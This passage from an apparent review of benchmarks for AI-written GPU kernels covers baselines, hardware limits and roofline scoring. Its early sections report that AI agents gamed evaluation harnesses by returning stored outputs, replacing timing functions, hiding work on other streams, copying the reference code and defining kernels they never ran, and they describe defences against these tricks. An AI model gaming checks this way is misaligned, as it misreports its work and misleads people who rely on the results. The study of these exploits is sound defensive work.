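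### Stored results

A timing loop repeats the same task, so a submission can calculate the answer once and return a copy from then on. Lin and colleagues found submissions that saved their output during the correctness test and later identified the inputs by their memory address. The harness now moves the inputs to a different address before every timed run and checks correctness on several random inputs. Clearing the L2 cache doesn't prevent this reuse, because the stored answer is in main memory.

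A kernel can also return the reference output if the harness has left it in the memory that the kernel receives. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which tests agents that improve kernels over many attempts, prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over, so the kernel can't receive that memory.

In the best-known case of this kind, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent system called the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025 and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside programmers soon found that some of the kernels didn't work as claimed. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its researchers later published robust-kbench, a benchmark designed to be harder to exploit.

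### Tampering with the environment

Submitted code often runs in the same Python process as the harness, so it can change the functions that the harness uses. Lin and colleagues found submissions that replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times. Their harness records the memory addresses of critical functions and checks afterwards that they haven't changed. Preparing the reference outputs and timings in a separate process also prevents the submission from accessing them.

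Other submissions contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which prevents anyone from reviewing the source. The harness uses a language model to check every submission for such cases before running it.

Static rules, which check the code without running it, can do part of this work with much less computation. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses them to reject programs that contain no CUDA kernel, pass all the required operations to a ready-made library or change their inputs. The agent's prompt also prohibits shortcuts, but the harness doesn't rely on this instruction.

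*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes rules against reward hacking in its specification. A submission gets credit for speed only if the harness observes its own kernel running on the chip. This is useful because a program can contain a kernel that it never uses, which a static rule may not detect.

### How often generated code exploits the harness

Lin and colleagues ran teams of optimising agents on their tasks and flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total:

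| Exploit | Flagged submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning a stored output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The kernels in the largest group calculate in 16-bit format, which makes them actually faster, so they do not evade the timer. Whether this is cheating depends on the task's rules and tolerance. The other 330 submissions are about 8% of the total.

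These agents worked in rounds and could build on earlier solutions that the harness had accepted, so the 14.5% figure doesn't measure how often a model cheats in a single attempt. It also depends partly on a language model's judgements, which may have missed some exploits and flagged some legitimate code.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports on live competitions on KernelBot, a platform for open GPU programming contests. KernelBot makes its evaluation code public, and participants used exploits that ranged from manipulating the timer to recording physically impossible scores. The team added a set of checks called KernelGuard, which combines rules written by experts, a test for impossible speeds and a language model that examines suspicious code. When the language model flags a new exploit with high confidence, the exploit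 is turned into an automatic rule that takes little compute to run.

Over 32 days in three contests for AMD chips, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks before KernelGuard and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) were hacks afterwards. The ninefold drop is encouraging, but the comparison has no control group. Some participants may have stopped attempting hacks because they knew about the checks, and others may have found exploits that nobody recognised. The rates also aren't comparable to SOL-ExecBench's 14.5%, because the contests included human participants and had different rules.

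Training on a benchmark can make exploits more common. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write CUDA by rewarding correct and fast kernels. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the PyTorch reference or wrapped it in other code. It rarely wrote a correct kernel, so these copies were often the only answers that earned a reward, and training strongly reinforced them. The team switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which had a better chance of writing correct kernels itself. The larger model still took shortcuts on some fusion tasks, writing kernels for the simple steps and leaving the convolution to PyTorch.

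*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found six kinds of shortcut during training. In some, the program called the PyTorch version and then ran a kernel that only copied the result. In others, it defined a kernel and never used it, or ran one and ignored the output. In these cases the timer correctly measures PyTorch's own speed, so the speedup is usually unremarkable, but the model is wrongly credited with a kernel it didn't write.

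### What the defences cost

SOL-ExecBench's ban on additional streams also rules out legitimate uses. A program with several small, independent kernels can sometimes finish sooner by running them at the same time. The benchmark's baseline comes partly from torch.compile, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that submissions may not be able to fully reproduce it without additional streams. They accept this because large kernels for language models usually gain little from several streams. That argument is weaker for tasks made up of many small operations.

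Their harness also relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which may keep freed memory for later use. Kernels that manage memory outside PyTorch can be at a disadvantage on tasks that fill more than half of the GPU's memory.

Rules against using ready-made libraries can discourage good engineering. *Kevin* gave no reward to any answer that contained a PyTorch functional operator. This ensures that the model writes its own kernels, but a programmer who wanted the fastest program would often use cuDNN for a large convolution and fuse only the steps around it.

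Automated judges also make mistakes. Those used by Zhang and colleagues flagged two legitimate kernels. Lin and colleagues have a person review every solution before it becomes a new baseline, which is practical for a few hundred tasks but not for the 180,000 submissions that KernelBot received in a month.

### Checking against physical limits

A measured time shorter than the hardware allows means that something is wrong, even if the cause is unknown. Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an H100 needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit format. A time very close to this minimum also deserves a closer look, because real kernels rarely use the hardware perfectly.

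This kind of check exposed a kernel in Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) that appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly sets values to zero during training) and softmax on an AMD MI300X. Its running time of 0.020 milliseconds implied about 1.7 quadrillion operations a second, far more than the chip can do in 32-bit format. The kernel had requested 256 bytes more shared memory than the hardware has. The AMD software of the time launched it anyway, and it returned meaningless numbers that were small enough to pass the correctness test.

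Wafer then added a repeat-run check like the one Shah and Shrestha used. The faulty kernel failed this check because its results changed from run to run. A newer version of AMD's software blocks the kernel from launching.

A check against physical limits misses exploits whose measured speeds are physically possible. Agarwal and colleagues used one to find the faulty softmax kernel with a speedup of 283, but it missed the one with a speedup of 1.74. Larger false speedups can pass when the baseline is slow. Lin and colleagues found that a solution can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware limit. In such a case, PyTorch takes more than 100 times as long as the limit, so a false speedup of 50 would pass the check.

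A legitimate kernel can also run faster than a calculated limit. The calculation usually assumes that every input comes from main memory, which is wrong if the data is still in the L2 cache. SOL-ExecBench also calculates the limit from only the shapes of the inputs, so it doesn't account for savings that depend on their values, such as long runs of repeated numbers. When a kernel beats the limit, Lin and colleagues therefore review both the kernel and the calculation.

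## How the choice of baseline changes a speedup

A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's, so a baseline that takes twice as long doubles every speedup. *AdaExplore* (2026) describes an agent that writes Triton kernels. The agent's best kernel for grouped-query attention, a common variant of the Transformer's central operation, ran 18.17 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. The same kernel took 6.5 times as long as the one in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels for running language models. Together, these figures imply that the FlashInfer kernel is about 118 times as fast as the reference.

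The baselines are closer in speed on a simpler task, which fuses an addition with a normalization. The agent's best kernel for this task was 7.22 times as fast as PyTorch and 1.75 times as fast as FlashInfer.

### The baselines in use

KernelBench and much of the work built on it use eager PyTorch with 32-bit numbers (float32) as the baseline. By default, matrix multiplications in this mode run on the ordinary CUDA cores. A harness can make the baseline faster by switching on TF32, which sends float32 matrix products to the Tensor Cores, or by using torch.compile. It can also replace PyTorch with a tuned library such as cuBLAS, or with an expert-written kernel for one operation.

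Even "the library" can mean several baselines. *CUDA-L2* (2025) trained a system to write 16-bit matrix multiplication kernels and tested it on 1,000 configurations on an A100. The kernels were 22.0% faster than PyTorch's matrix multiplication and 19.2% faster than cuBLAS, but only 11.4% faster than cuBLASLt, a more flexible version of cuBLAS, after automatic tuning chose cuBLASLt's settings.

*KernelGenBench* took its tasks from three sources and compared each kernel with the code it was meant to replace. On an A100, kernels written by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 ran at 0.86 times the speed of PyTorch's own operations, 1.02 times the speed of kernels from vLLM (software for serving language models), and 0.51 times the speed of cuBLAS. The tasks also differ between sources, so the baseline doesn't explain all of the variation. But code used in production, such as vLLM's, can be much easier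 to beat than a chip maker's library, such as cuBLAS. Claude Code solved 94% of the cuBLAS tasks and only 68% of the vLLM tasks, even though its kernels were slower relative to cuBLAS.

### TF32 and KernelBench-Verified

A float32 number has 23 fraction bits, which set its precision. TF32 covers the same range but keeps only 10 of those bits. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, and it can make a large matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast. It doesn't speed up operations such as ReLU, which contain no matrix products.

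Zhang and colleagues built *KernelBench-Verified* around this setting. In May 2026 they gave seven models the standard KernelBench prompt and asked for CUDA. Each model made five independent attempts per task, without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. All tests ran on an H200. The team excluded the three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero, leaving 247 of the 250 tasks. GPT-5.5 had noticed the constant output in all three and recorded speedups of 71, 34 and 235 on them. Including them would have raised its Level 2 average from 0.85 to about 0.98.

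These averages are geometric means, so speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. They cover only the tasks that a model solved. The first five columns of numbers below use the TF32 baseline and the hidden inputs described earlier, while the last comes from a separate experiment in BF16, a 16-bit format.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks | Tasks faster than PyTorch | Level 2 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
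| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 53.0% | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 51.4% | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 39.7% | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 42.1% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 40.5% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 42.9% | 1.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 40.9% | 1.10 |

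With the float32 baseline and the standard tests, GPT-5.5's overall average was 1.43. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes. At Level 2, the new baseline alone lowered the model's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. At Level 1, the hidden inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. This makes sense because Level 2 has many matrix products, while Level 1 has many simple operations on which a model can take a shortcut.

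TF32 has most of its effect on a minority of tasks. It cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59 of the 250 tasks, 37 of them in Level 2. If the other Level 2 tasks hardly changed, the baseline must have become about five times as fast on those 37 to lower the Level 2 speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

Zhang and colleagues say the typical kernel is slightly slower than PyTorch. That fits five of the models, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat PyTorch on just over half of the tasks. Their average speedups are below 1 because their slow kernels lower the average more than their fast ones raise it.

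### Why BF16 gives the opposite result

BF16 also has the same range as float32 but only 7 fraction bits. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for BF16 matrix products by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models for BF16 kernels and ran the baseline in BF16 too, GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 at Level 2, and five of the seven models were faster than PyTorch on average at that level.

Part of the difference could come from which tasks each average covers. GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16 and 99.0% in float32. A difference like this can change an average substantially. For example, tightening the float32 tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered GPT-5.5's correctness at Level 1 from 99% to 83% and raised its average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25, because the excluded kernels were mostly slow.

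Zhang and colleagues argue that a matrix product takes half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so the memory traffic that fusion saves becomes a larger share of the running time. This explanation is not convincing, because a BF16 number takes up two bytes instead of four. The memory traffic therefore also halves, and the balance between arithmetic and memory should stay about the same.

Their main example has the same problem. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller steps. GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the rest, for a speedup of 0.21 against the TF32 baseline and 1.70 in BF16. The team estimates that the TF32 baseline spends about 0.8 milliseconds on the multiplication and 0.15 on the other steps. At a speedup of 0.21, the generated program took about 4.5 milliseconds, which poor fusion of such short steps is unlikely to explain. In BF16 the estimates are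 0.4 and 0.15 milliseconds, so even if fusion removed the smaller steps entirely, the speedup could not exceed about 1.4.

The generated program more likely ran its matrix product in ordinary float32. cuBLAS uses Tensor Cores for BF16 automatically, but a PyTorch program uses TF32 only if someone turns it on. *KernelBench-Verified* replaces the baseline time and leaves the generated code unchanged. If TF32 was on for the baseline and off for the generated program, the generated program would take several times as long even if both called the same library for the same product.

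Another of the team's examples fits this reading. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote a three-layer network as ordinary PyTorch matrix multiplications with the weights stored in a different order, and it ran at 0.26 times the baseline's speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the time spent copying weights and the loss of an optimised PyTorch path, but a nearly fourfold slowdown is large for a change in storage order.

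None of this proves that the settings differed, but the team lists as a limitation that the TF32 baseline penalises models that pass work to cuBLAS, and says the penalty is intended. The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 may therefore combine a fair correction with an unfair one. The TF32 baseline removes the unfair advantage that programs using TF32 or 16-bit arithmetic had over a float32 baseline, but it also makes programs that stayed in float32 look slow because of a setting. Timing every program again with TF32 on for both sides would show how large each effect is.

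### Whether the TF32 baseline is fair

The best argument for the TF32 baseline is that someone who wants a faster neural network and can tolerate TF32 will turn it on before commissioning a new kernel, since it takes one line of code. A kernel that only matches TF32's speed is no improvement for them. Zhang and colleagues also consider the loss of accuracy negligible when running neural networks.

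A model told to preserve float32 cannot use TF32 without breaking its instructions, although the baseline can. On a large matrix multiplication, Tensor Cores can give the baseline up to an eightfold advantage, which better tiling on the CUDA cores cannot make up. A speedup below 1 then mainly reflects the speed lost by following the instruction.

Without such an instruction, what a model can safely do depends on the correctness test. TF32 rounds each input with an error of up to about one part in 2,000. A matrix product of mostly positive numbers will normally stay within a tolerance of 0.001, but when large positive and negative terms cancel, the error can be large relative to the result. A harness that compares outputs with a float32 reference might therefore reject a TF32 kernel and still use TF32 for its baseline. It could avoid this by applying the same correctness test to the baseline.

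The choice of baseline can also unfairly favor the generated kernel. *CuTeGen* compared its own agent with an earlier one, CudaForge, and found that CudaForge had lowered the precision in 24% of the cases for which it reported a speedup, often by calculating in 16-bit format. When such a kernel is compared with a float32 baseline, the speedup includes the gain from faster arithmetic as well as any gain from better programming. Lin and colleagues, as described earlier, flagged calculating in lower precision than a task requires as an exploit, but another benchmark builds lower precision into its baseline.

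In a fair comparison, the baseline and the generated kernels are allowed to use the same precision. If the task requires full float32, TF32 should be off for the baseline, and the tolerance should be strict enough to reject kernels that use it. If TF32 is acceptable, this should be stated in the prompt, and TF32 should be on for both. The BF16 experiment comes closest to this, because BF16 was specified in the prompt and both sides used it. It gives a better estimate of the speedup from fusion over eager PyTorch than the TF32 comparison does, though it covers fewer solved tasks.

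### What torch.compile would change

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for keeping eager PyTorch as the baseline. First, they say torch.compile fails on some programs, including ones with dynamic control flow, and on many of the patterns in KernelBench Level 3. Second, they wanted to correct the standard KernelBench procedure, which uses eager mode, without replacing it. Third, they consider beating eager PyTorch and beating a compiler to be separate questions.

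The last two reasons are sound for a study of how KernelBench scores become inflated. The first is weaker, because a harness can fall back on eager mode when compilation fails. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar by taking the fastest of several PyTorch timings as their baseline. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a generated kernel must outperform automatic compilation to be useful in practice, and that a compiled baseline would widen the gap at Levels 2 and 3.

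One Level 1 task calculates GELU from a formula that eager PyTorch runs as seven separate kernels. GPT-5.5 wrote a single fused kernel that passed all the hidden tests, with a speedup of 8.52 over eager mode. TF32 makes no difference to this result. But torch.compile is designed to fuse this kind of chain of operations, so much of the speedup might disappear if the baseline were compiled. The same doubt applies to the BF16 average speedup of 1.63, which is also relative to eager mode.

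*Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trains a model to write Triton, reports speedups over both eager PyTorch and torch.compile. Generally, fewer kernels beat torch.compile than beat eager PyTorch, both for its own model and for leading commercial ones. Using torch.compile as the baseline also filters out trivial changes that save a little time in eager mode. This makes it a better baseline for both testing and training rewards, because a model gains less from such changes.

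### Comparisons with expert code

Xing and colleagues used FlashInfer as the baseline for *FlashInfer-Bench*, and PyTorch for operations that FlashInfer lacks, such as BF16 matrix multiplication. The tasks cover 41 kernel configurations and 1,600 sets of inputs, drawn from real use of three language models. For matrix multiplication in Triton, and for grouped-query attention in both CUDA and Triton, kernels written by the 2025 models they tested failed to reach half of the baseline's speed on more than half of the inputs.

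RMSNorm, a memory-bound normalization, was the exception. Its generated kernels came close to FlashInfer or beat it, because an expert can do little to improve a kernel that already uses the full memory bandwidth.

GPT-5's CUDA attention kernel calculated the softmax in a way that saves memory, but did the arithmetic one number at a time in float32, without tiles or Tensor Cores. When Xing and colleagues described the missing techniques in the prompt, the model didn't produce a correct kernel that used them in ten attempts. For matrix multiplication, GPT-5's Triton kernel took 0.11 milliseconds and its CUDA kernel took 0.5, largely because the Triton compiler used the B200's newest Tensor Core instructions, while the model's CUDA code used older ones.

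*CUDAHercules* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) extended the comparison from single kernels to larger modules and full applications on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. It compared generated code with the best human-written system for each task. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often wrote code that compiled and passed the tests, but rarely found the optimisations needed to match the experts. Fewer programs succeeded on the full applications, which also had to pass checks specific to their field. Feedback sometimes made the code more correct but pushed it towards slow, safe methods.

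Yang and colleagues used two baselines for the same kernels in Atrex-Bench, their benchmark from Alibaba. It contains 30 operations and 440 input sizes, and ran mainly on an accelerator from an unnamed chip maker other than NVIDIA. The table gives each agent's median speedup over the operations it solved:

| Agent | Against torch.compile | Against the production kernel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.06 | 0.85 |
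| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.29 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 0.12 |

GPT-5.5's kernels look three times as fast as torch.compile's but 15% slower than production code. The ranking also changes with the baseline. GPT-5.5 is ahead of Opus against torch.compile but behind it against production code, and Qwen3.7-Max drops from third place to fifth. A benchmark that used only torch.compile as the baseline would have suggested that three of the agents were ready to replace existing code.

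The newest comparison is much more favourable to AI. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent only a goal and some constraints, including a ban on looking at the existing implementation. The agent had to build its own tests and timing code. Most sessions used Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than any model in the other studies. For each input size, the baseline was the fastest human-maintained library kernel that passed the same correctness test.

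On a B200, the agent's kernels beat the libraries on eight of ten operations, with average speedups between 1.14 and 2.34. They roughly tied on one (0.99) and were slower on the forward pass of FlashAttention-4 (0.77). On that forward pass, a kernel from AVO, a specialised AI agent, was 1.18 times as fast as the human-written library.

*JustGoal* makes the earlier findings out of date as a general verdict on AI and expert code. It doesn't show how much of the change comes from the model, because the agent could also test and revise its work over a long session, while the models in *KernelBench-Verified* had no feedback. The comparison also favours the agent because each session optimised a kernel for a single input size, while a library has to serve many. The result is a real saving for a company that runs one size millions of times a day, but it doesn't mean that the agent wrote a better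 library.

An expert baseline can also be weak on unusual inputs. In a further experiment, with a more elaborate agent, Yang and colleagues obtained an attention kernel 1.11 times as fast as the production version. The input was a single sequence of 65,556 tokens with dimensions that fit the hardware's tiles badly. On this input, the production kernel reached only about 36% of the hardware limit.

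### Library calls as answers

A program can match an expert-written baseline by calling a library that experts wrote. In *FlashInfer-Bench*, the agents did well on matrix multiplication in CUDA because those based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 sometimes called cuBLAS. The baseline for this task was PyTorch, which normally calls cuBLAS too, so these results mostly compare two ways of calling the same library. The benchmark's public leaderboard highlights the share of kernels that run at more than 95% of the baseline's speed, and a program can pass that threshold by calling a library, without containing a new kernel.

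Yang and colleagues found the same behaviour on a larger scale among agents asked to write FlyDSL kernels. Some agents answered attention tasks with PyTorch's built-in attention function and matrix multiplications with a ready-made kernel from AITER, AMD's kernel library. Others wrote Triton instead of FlyDSL. Kimi-K2.6 fully solved 23 of the 30 operations, but its code spent most of its GPU time in FlyDSL on only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fully solved 18 and used mainly FlyDSL on 6. Claude Opus 4.7 used mainly FlyDSL on 26, more than the 24 it fully solved.

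A program can record a large speedup over a slow baseline by calling a fast library routine that the baseline didn't use. If the baseline already uses the best routine with the same settings, the call gives a speedup of about 1. A strong baseline therefore removes most of the false speedup, but the program still gets credit for correctness.

*KernelGenBench* blocks such answers. It scans the code for forbidden calls. Then it runs the program normally, replaces the Triton kernel with one that does nothing, and runs the program again. If the output stays the same, the kernel contributed nothing to it. On NVIDIA hardware, the harness also checks a log of what the GPU ran for signs of Triton. These checks stopped 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five.

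Whether to block library calls depends on the purpose of the test. Xing and colleagues recommend restricting them during training, so that the model learns to write kernels, and allowing them when the model is in use, where the fastest program is the best answer. A benchmark could report separate scores with and without libraries.

### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Baseline |
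|---|---|
| Did the model improve the program it was given? | Eager PyTorch at the precision the task requires |
| Would the kernel save a PyTorch user time? | The faster of eager PyTorch and torch.compile, with TF32 or a 16-bit format wherever the kernel may use it |
| Can the kernel replace a library routine? | The library, tuned for the same input sizes |
| Can the model match expert programmers? | The fastest expert kernel that passes the same tests on the same GPU |

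Eager PyTorch in float32 is a useful baseline for tracking models over time, because it is easy to run and many published results use it. A speedup over it is weak evidence that a kernel is useful in practice, and even weaker evidence that a model has outdone an expert. The standard KernelBench speedup of 1.43 and the later 0.88 are hard to interpret when deciding whether to use a generated kernel, because neither baseline is compiled and the second comparison may not treat the kernel and the baseline alike.

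Software baselines also change. A library update can turn a speedup of 1.1 into 0.9 even if the kernel stays the same, so results should be reported with the library's version and settings. *KernelGenBench* fixes both, using vLLM 0.13.0 and cuBLAS 12.4 in all its tests. This keeps its scores comparable, but they will gradually stop showing how kernels compare with the best available alternative.

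## Scoring speed against the hardware limit

A speedup depends on the software baseline, and baselines differ and change over time. The hardware limit is the shortest running time that a GPU's peak arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow for a task, and it stays the same for a given GPU. Several benchmarks therefore score a kernel by how close it comes to this limit. Calculating the limit requires counting the work in the task, and the counting method can change the score a great deal.

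### The roofline model

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the usual method, the roofline model, in 2009. Suppose a kernel performs F operations and moves B bytes to and from main memory. The GPU's peak arithmetic rate is P and its memory bandwidth is β. The arithmetic takes at least F/P and the data movement at least B/β. At best the two overlap completely, so the running time T satisfies

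$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{B}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing F by this shortest time gives the highest rate the kernel can reach. Since F/B is the arithmetic intensity introduced earlier,

$$\text{attainable rate} = \min(P,\ \beta \times \text{arithmetic intensity})$$

On a graph of rate against intensity, the bandwidth term is a rising line and the peak rate is a flat one, so they look like a roof. The lines meet at the threshold between memory-bound and compute-bound work. For NVIDIA's A40, Zhu and colleagues give a peak of 37.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second and a bandwidth of 696 gigabytes a second, so the threshold is about 54 operations per byte.

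A ReLU on 32-bit numbers does one operation for every eight bytes it moves, so memory bandwidth limits it to 87 billion operations a second on the A40. A kernel that reaches 80 billion uses only 0.2% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity, but it has almost no room to improve.

The peak rate must match the precision that the task allows. On an A100, a compute-bound kernel could score 80% against the ordinary 32-bit peak but only 10% against the TF32 peak. In Atrex-Bench, Yang and colleagues use a separate peak for each number format.

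### Measuring the work from the kernel

CUDABench runs each correct kernel under Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler, which measures the running time, the number of operations and the amount of data moved. Its Performance-Score is the achieved rate divided by the attainable rate. For a memory-bound kernel, F cancels out:

$$\frac{F/T}{\beta \times F/B} = \frac{B/T}{\beta}$$

For a memory-bound kernel, the score is the share of memory bandwidth used. For a compute-bound kernel, the score is (F/T)/P, the share of arithmetic capacity used.

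This is a good measure of how busy the hardware was, but unnecessary work also keeps hardware busy. In a constructed example, a memory-bound task must move 2 GB of data on a GPU with a bandwidth of 1 terabyte a second, so its limit is 2 milliseconds. Kernel A moves only the necessary data, while kernel B also writes intermediate results to main memory and reads them back.

| | Kernel A | Kernel B |
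|---|---|---|
| Data moved | 2 GB | 6 GB |
| Running time | 2.5 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Score based on the data the kernel moved | 80% | 95% |
| Score based on the 2 GB the task needs | 80% | 32% |

Kernel B is 2.5 times slower than the other kernel but gets the higher Performance-Score. Fixing the work at 2 GB for both gives the faster kernel the higher score.

Unnecessary arithmetic can have the same effect. Multiplying two upper-triangular matrices takes about a sixth of the operations of a full matrix product. A kernel that did the full product at the GPU's peak rate would score 100%, even though one that skipped the zeros could be several times as fast.

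An example from Zhu and colleagues also shows how much the score depends on the measured work. They timed two kernels on the A40 that calculate the mean squared error, the average squared difference between two lists of numbers. The original ran at 115.4 billion operations a second and scored 0.4%. A version optimised by language models performed 2.6 times as many operations a second (295.2 billion), but its score was almost 200 times as high (78.6%).

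The two versions had different attainable rates. Dividing each version's rate by its score gives about 29 trillion operations a second for the original and 0.376 trillion for the optimised version. The corresponding intensities are about 41 and 0.54 operations per byte. A mean squared error takes roughly three operations for each pair of 4-byte numbers, or 0.375 per byte, so 0.54 is plausible but 41 is far too high for data read from main memory. Perhaps the original kernel read most of its data from the cache, which would have reduced the main-memory traffic that the profiler recorded. If both versions did the same number of operations, the optimised one was 2.6 times as fast, which is a useful gain but much smaller than the increase in score.

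On an RTX 4090, the same kernels scored 0.3% and 74.8%. Zhu and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence that the score doesn't depend on the hardware. Even if the score is fairly independent of the hardware, it may still be misleading, because the same mismatch between the roofs occurs on both GPUs.

### Fixing the work for each task

KernelBenchX avoids this problem by fixing F and B for each task. Wang and colleagues take both numbers from an idealised implementation, calculate the kernel's bandwidth use and compute use, and keep the larger:

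$$\max\left(\frac{B}{T\beta},\ \frac{F}{TP}\right) = \frac{\max(B/\beta,\ F/P)}{T}$$

The numerator on the right is the roofline limit, so this score is the limit divided by the running time. Moving extra data or doing extra arithmetic doesn't raise a kernel's score.

Among correct kernels, average efficiency was 68.1% for KernelAgent, 60.7% for AutoTriton, 54.2% for Claude and 50.0% for GEAK. Ranking the methods by average speedup over PyTorch gives the same order, but efficiency also gives an idea of how much faster the kernels could be. GEAK's average speedup of 1.15 could come from kernels close to the hardware limit or far from it, while its efficiency of 50% suggests that a perfect kernel would be roughly twice as fast.

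Atrex-Bench also sets a limit for every task and input size, and hides these limits from the agents while they write their kernels. The best of six agents reached 10.7% of the limit when Yang and colleagues weighted each operation by its share of GPU time in Alibaba's production systems. Attention accounted for 36.1% of the weight. The KernelBenchX percentages are much higher partly because they cover only the tasks that each method solved, which were often simple.

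### How SOLAR calculates a limit

Before a benchmark can set a fixed amount of work for each program, someone has to count that work, which is slow to do by hand for hundreds of programs. In *SOLAR*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) first asked a language model for the limit directly. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 83% of 270 KernelBench problems but on only 38% of those in Level 3. Of its 46 wrong answers, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten.

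SOLAR, the NVIDIA tool that the paper describes, uses the language model only to rewrite the source program as simple loops. SOLAR then runs both programs to check that their outputs match. An ordinary compiler turns the loops into a graph of operations that lists the dimensions of every input and output, and SOLAR uses this graph to count the arithmetic and the minimum data moved. For example, multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MKN multiplications with their additions, and moves at least MK + KN + MN numbers. SOLAR then applies the roofline formula to these counts and the GPU's specifications. Like a correctness test for kernels, the output check can pass a wrong translation if the sampled inputs don't expose the mistake.

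Lin and colleagues work through a task from the Jamba language model, which multiplies two matrices and adds another array to the result. The task moves about 126 MB of data and performs 427 operations per byte. On a B200, moving the data at 8 terabytes a second takes about 0.016 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds. The hardware limit is the longer of these two times, 0.06 milliseconds.

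SOLAR can count the data movement in three ways:

- The unfused count assumes that every operation writes its result to main memory and the next one reads it back.
- The fused count leaves out these intermediate trips wherever operations can share a kernel.
- The cache-aware count also allows for the limited size of on-chip memory, which forces a kernel to read some data more than once.

Fusing a linear layer with the matrix product that follows it reduces memory traffic from 2.03 to 0.99 MB. On an H100, this lowers the minimum possible runtime from 1.00 to 0.82 microseconds and changes the task from memory-bound to compute-bound.

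### Limits that are too short or too long

The fused count assumes unlimited on-chip memory, so each input enters the chip once and each output leaves it once. Under that assumption, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 32-bit numbers moves 0.2 GB. The earlier kernel with tiles 128 numbers wide moves 4.3 GB if the caches don't reduce this traffic.

This assumption makes some programs look much easier to speed up than they are. On KernelBench's Level 1, Huang and colleagues found that eager PyTorch took 4.3 times as long as the fused limit on average, but only 1.9 times as long as the cache-aware limit. The ratio to the fused limit was 54.6 on Level 3, where the fused count assumes that intermediate results of whole neural networks can stay on the chip. Much of that gap is probably impossible to close. The unfused count is not a safe replacement, because a good fused kernel can run faster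 than the limit it gives. Lin and colleagues' formula for SOL-ExecBench uses the fused count, although SOLAR also supports the cache-aware one.

A limit can also be too short because it leaves out necessary work. Rooflines based on floating-point operations ignore the integer calculations used in sorting and computing addresses. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026), a study of data processing on GPUs, uses a roofline that counts instructions instead. On NVIDIA's L4, a program becomes limited by instructions at 44.0 instructions per 32 bytes, compared with 8.3 on the GH200, which has far more bandwidth. Three SOL-ExecBench problems consist mostly of integer and Boolean calculations, so a limit based on floating-point work and memory traffic may be unreachable for them.

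Power limits and heat can also keep a real GPU below its calculated peak. Huang and colleagues observed no running time shorter than SOLAR's limits. This test can reveal a limit that is too long, but it would miss one that is too short, even by a factor of ten.

SOLAR's limits apply to the steps in the reference program, so they can be too long when a kernel finds a shortcut. For example, a kernel can solve KernelBench's diagonal matrix task by scaling rows. SOLAR can find some savings itself, such as a better order for a chain of matrix products, which halved the arithmetic in one DeepSeek operation. However, it misses savings that depend on the data's values.

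### The SOL score

SOL stands for "speed of light", NVIDIA's name for the hardware limit. The SOL score uses both a limit and a baseline. Call the kernel's running time T_k, the baseline's T_b and the limit T_SOL. The score compares how far the kernel and the baseline each are above the limit:

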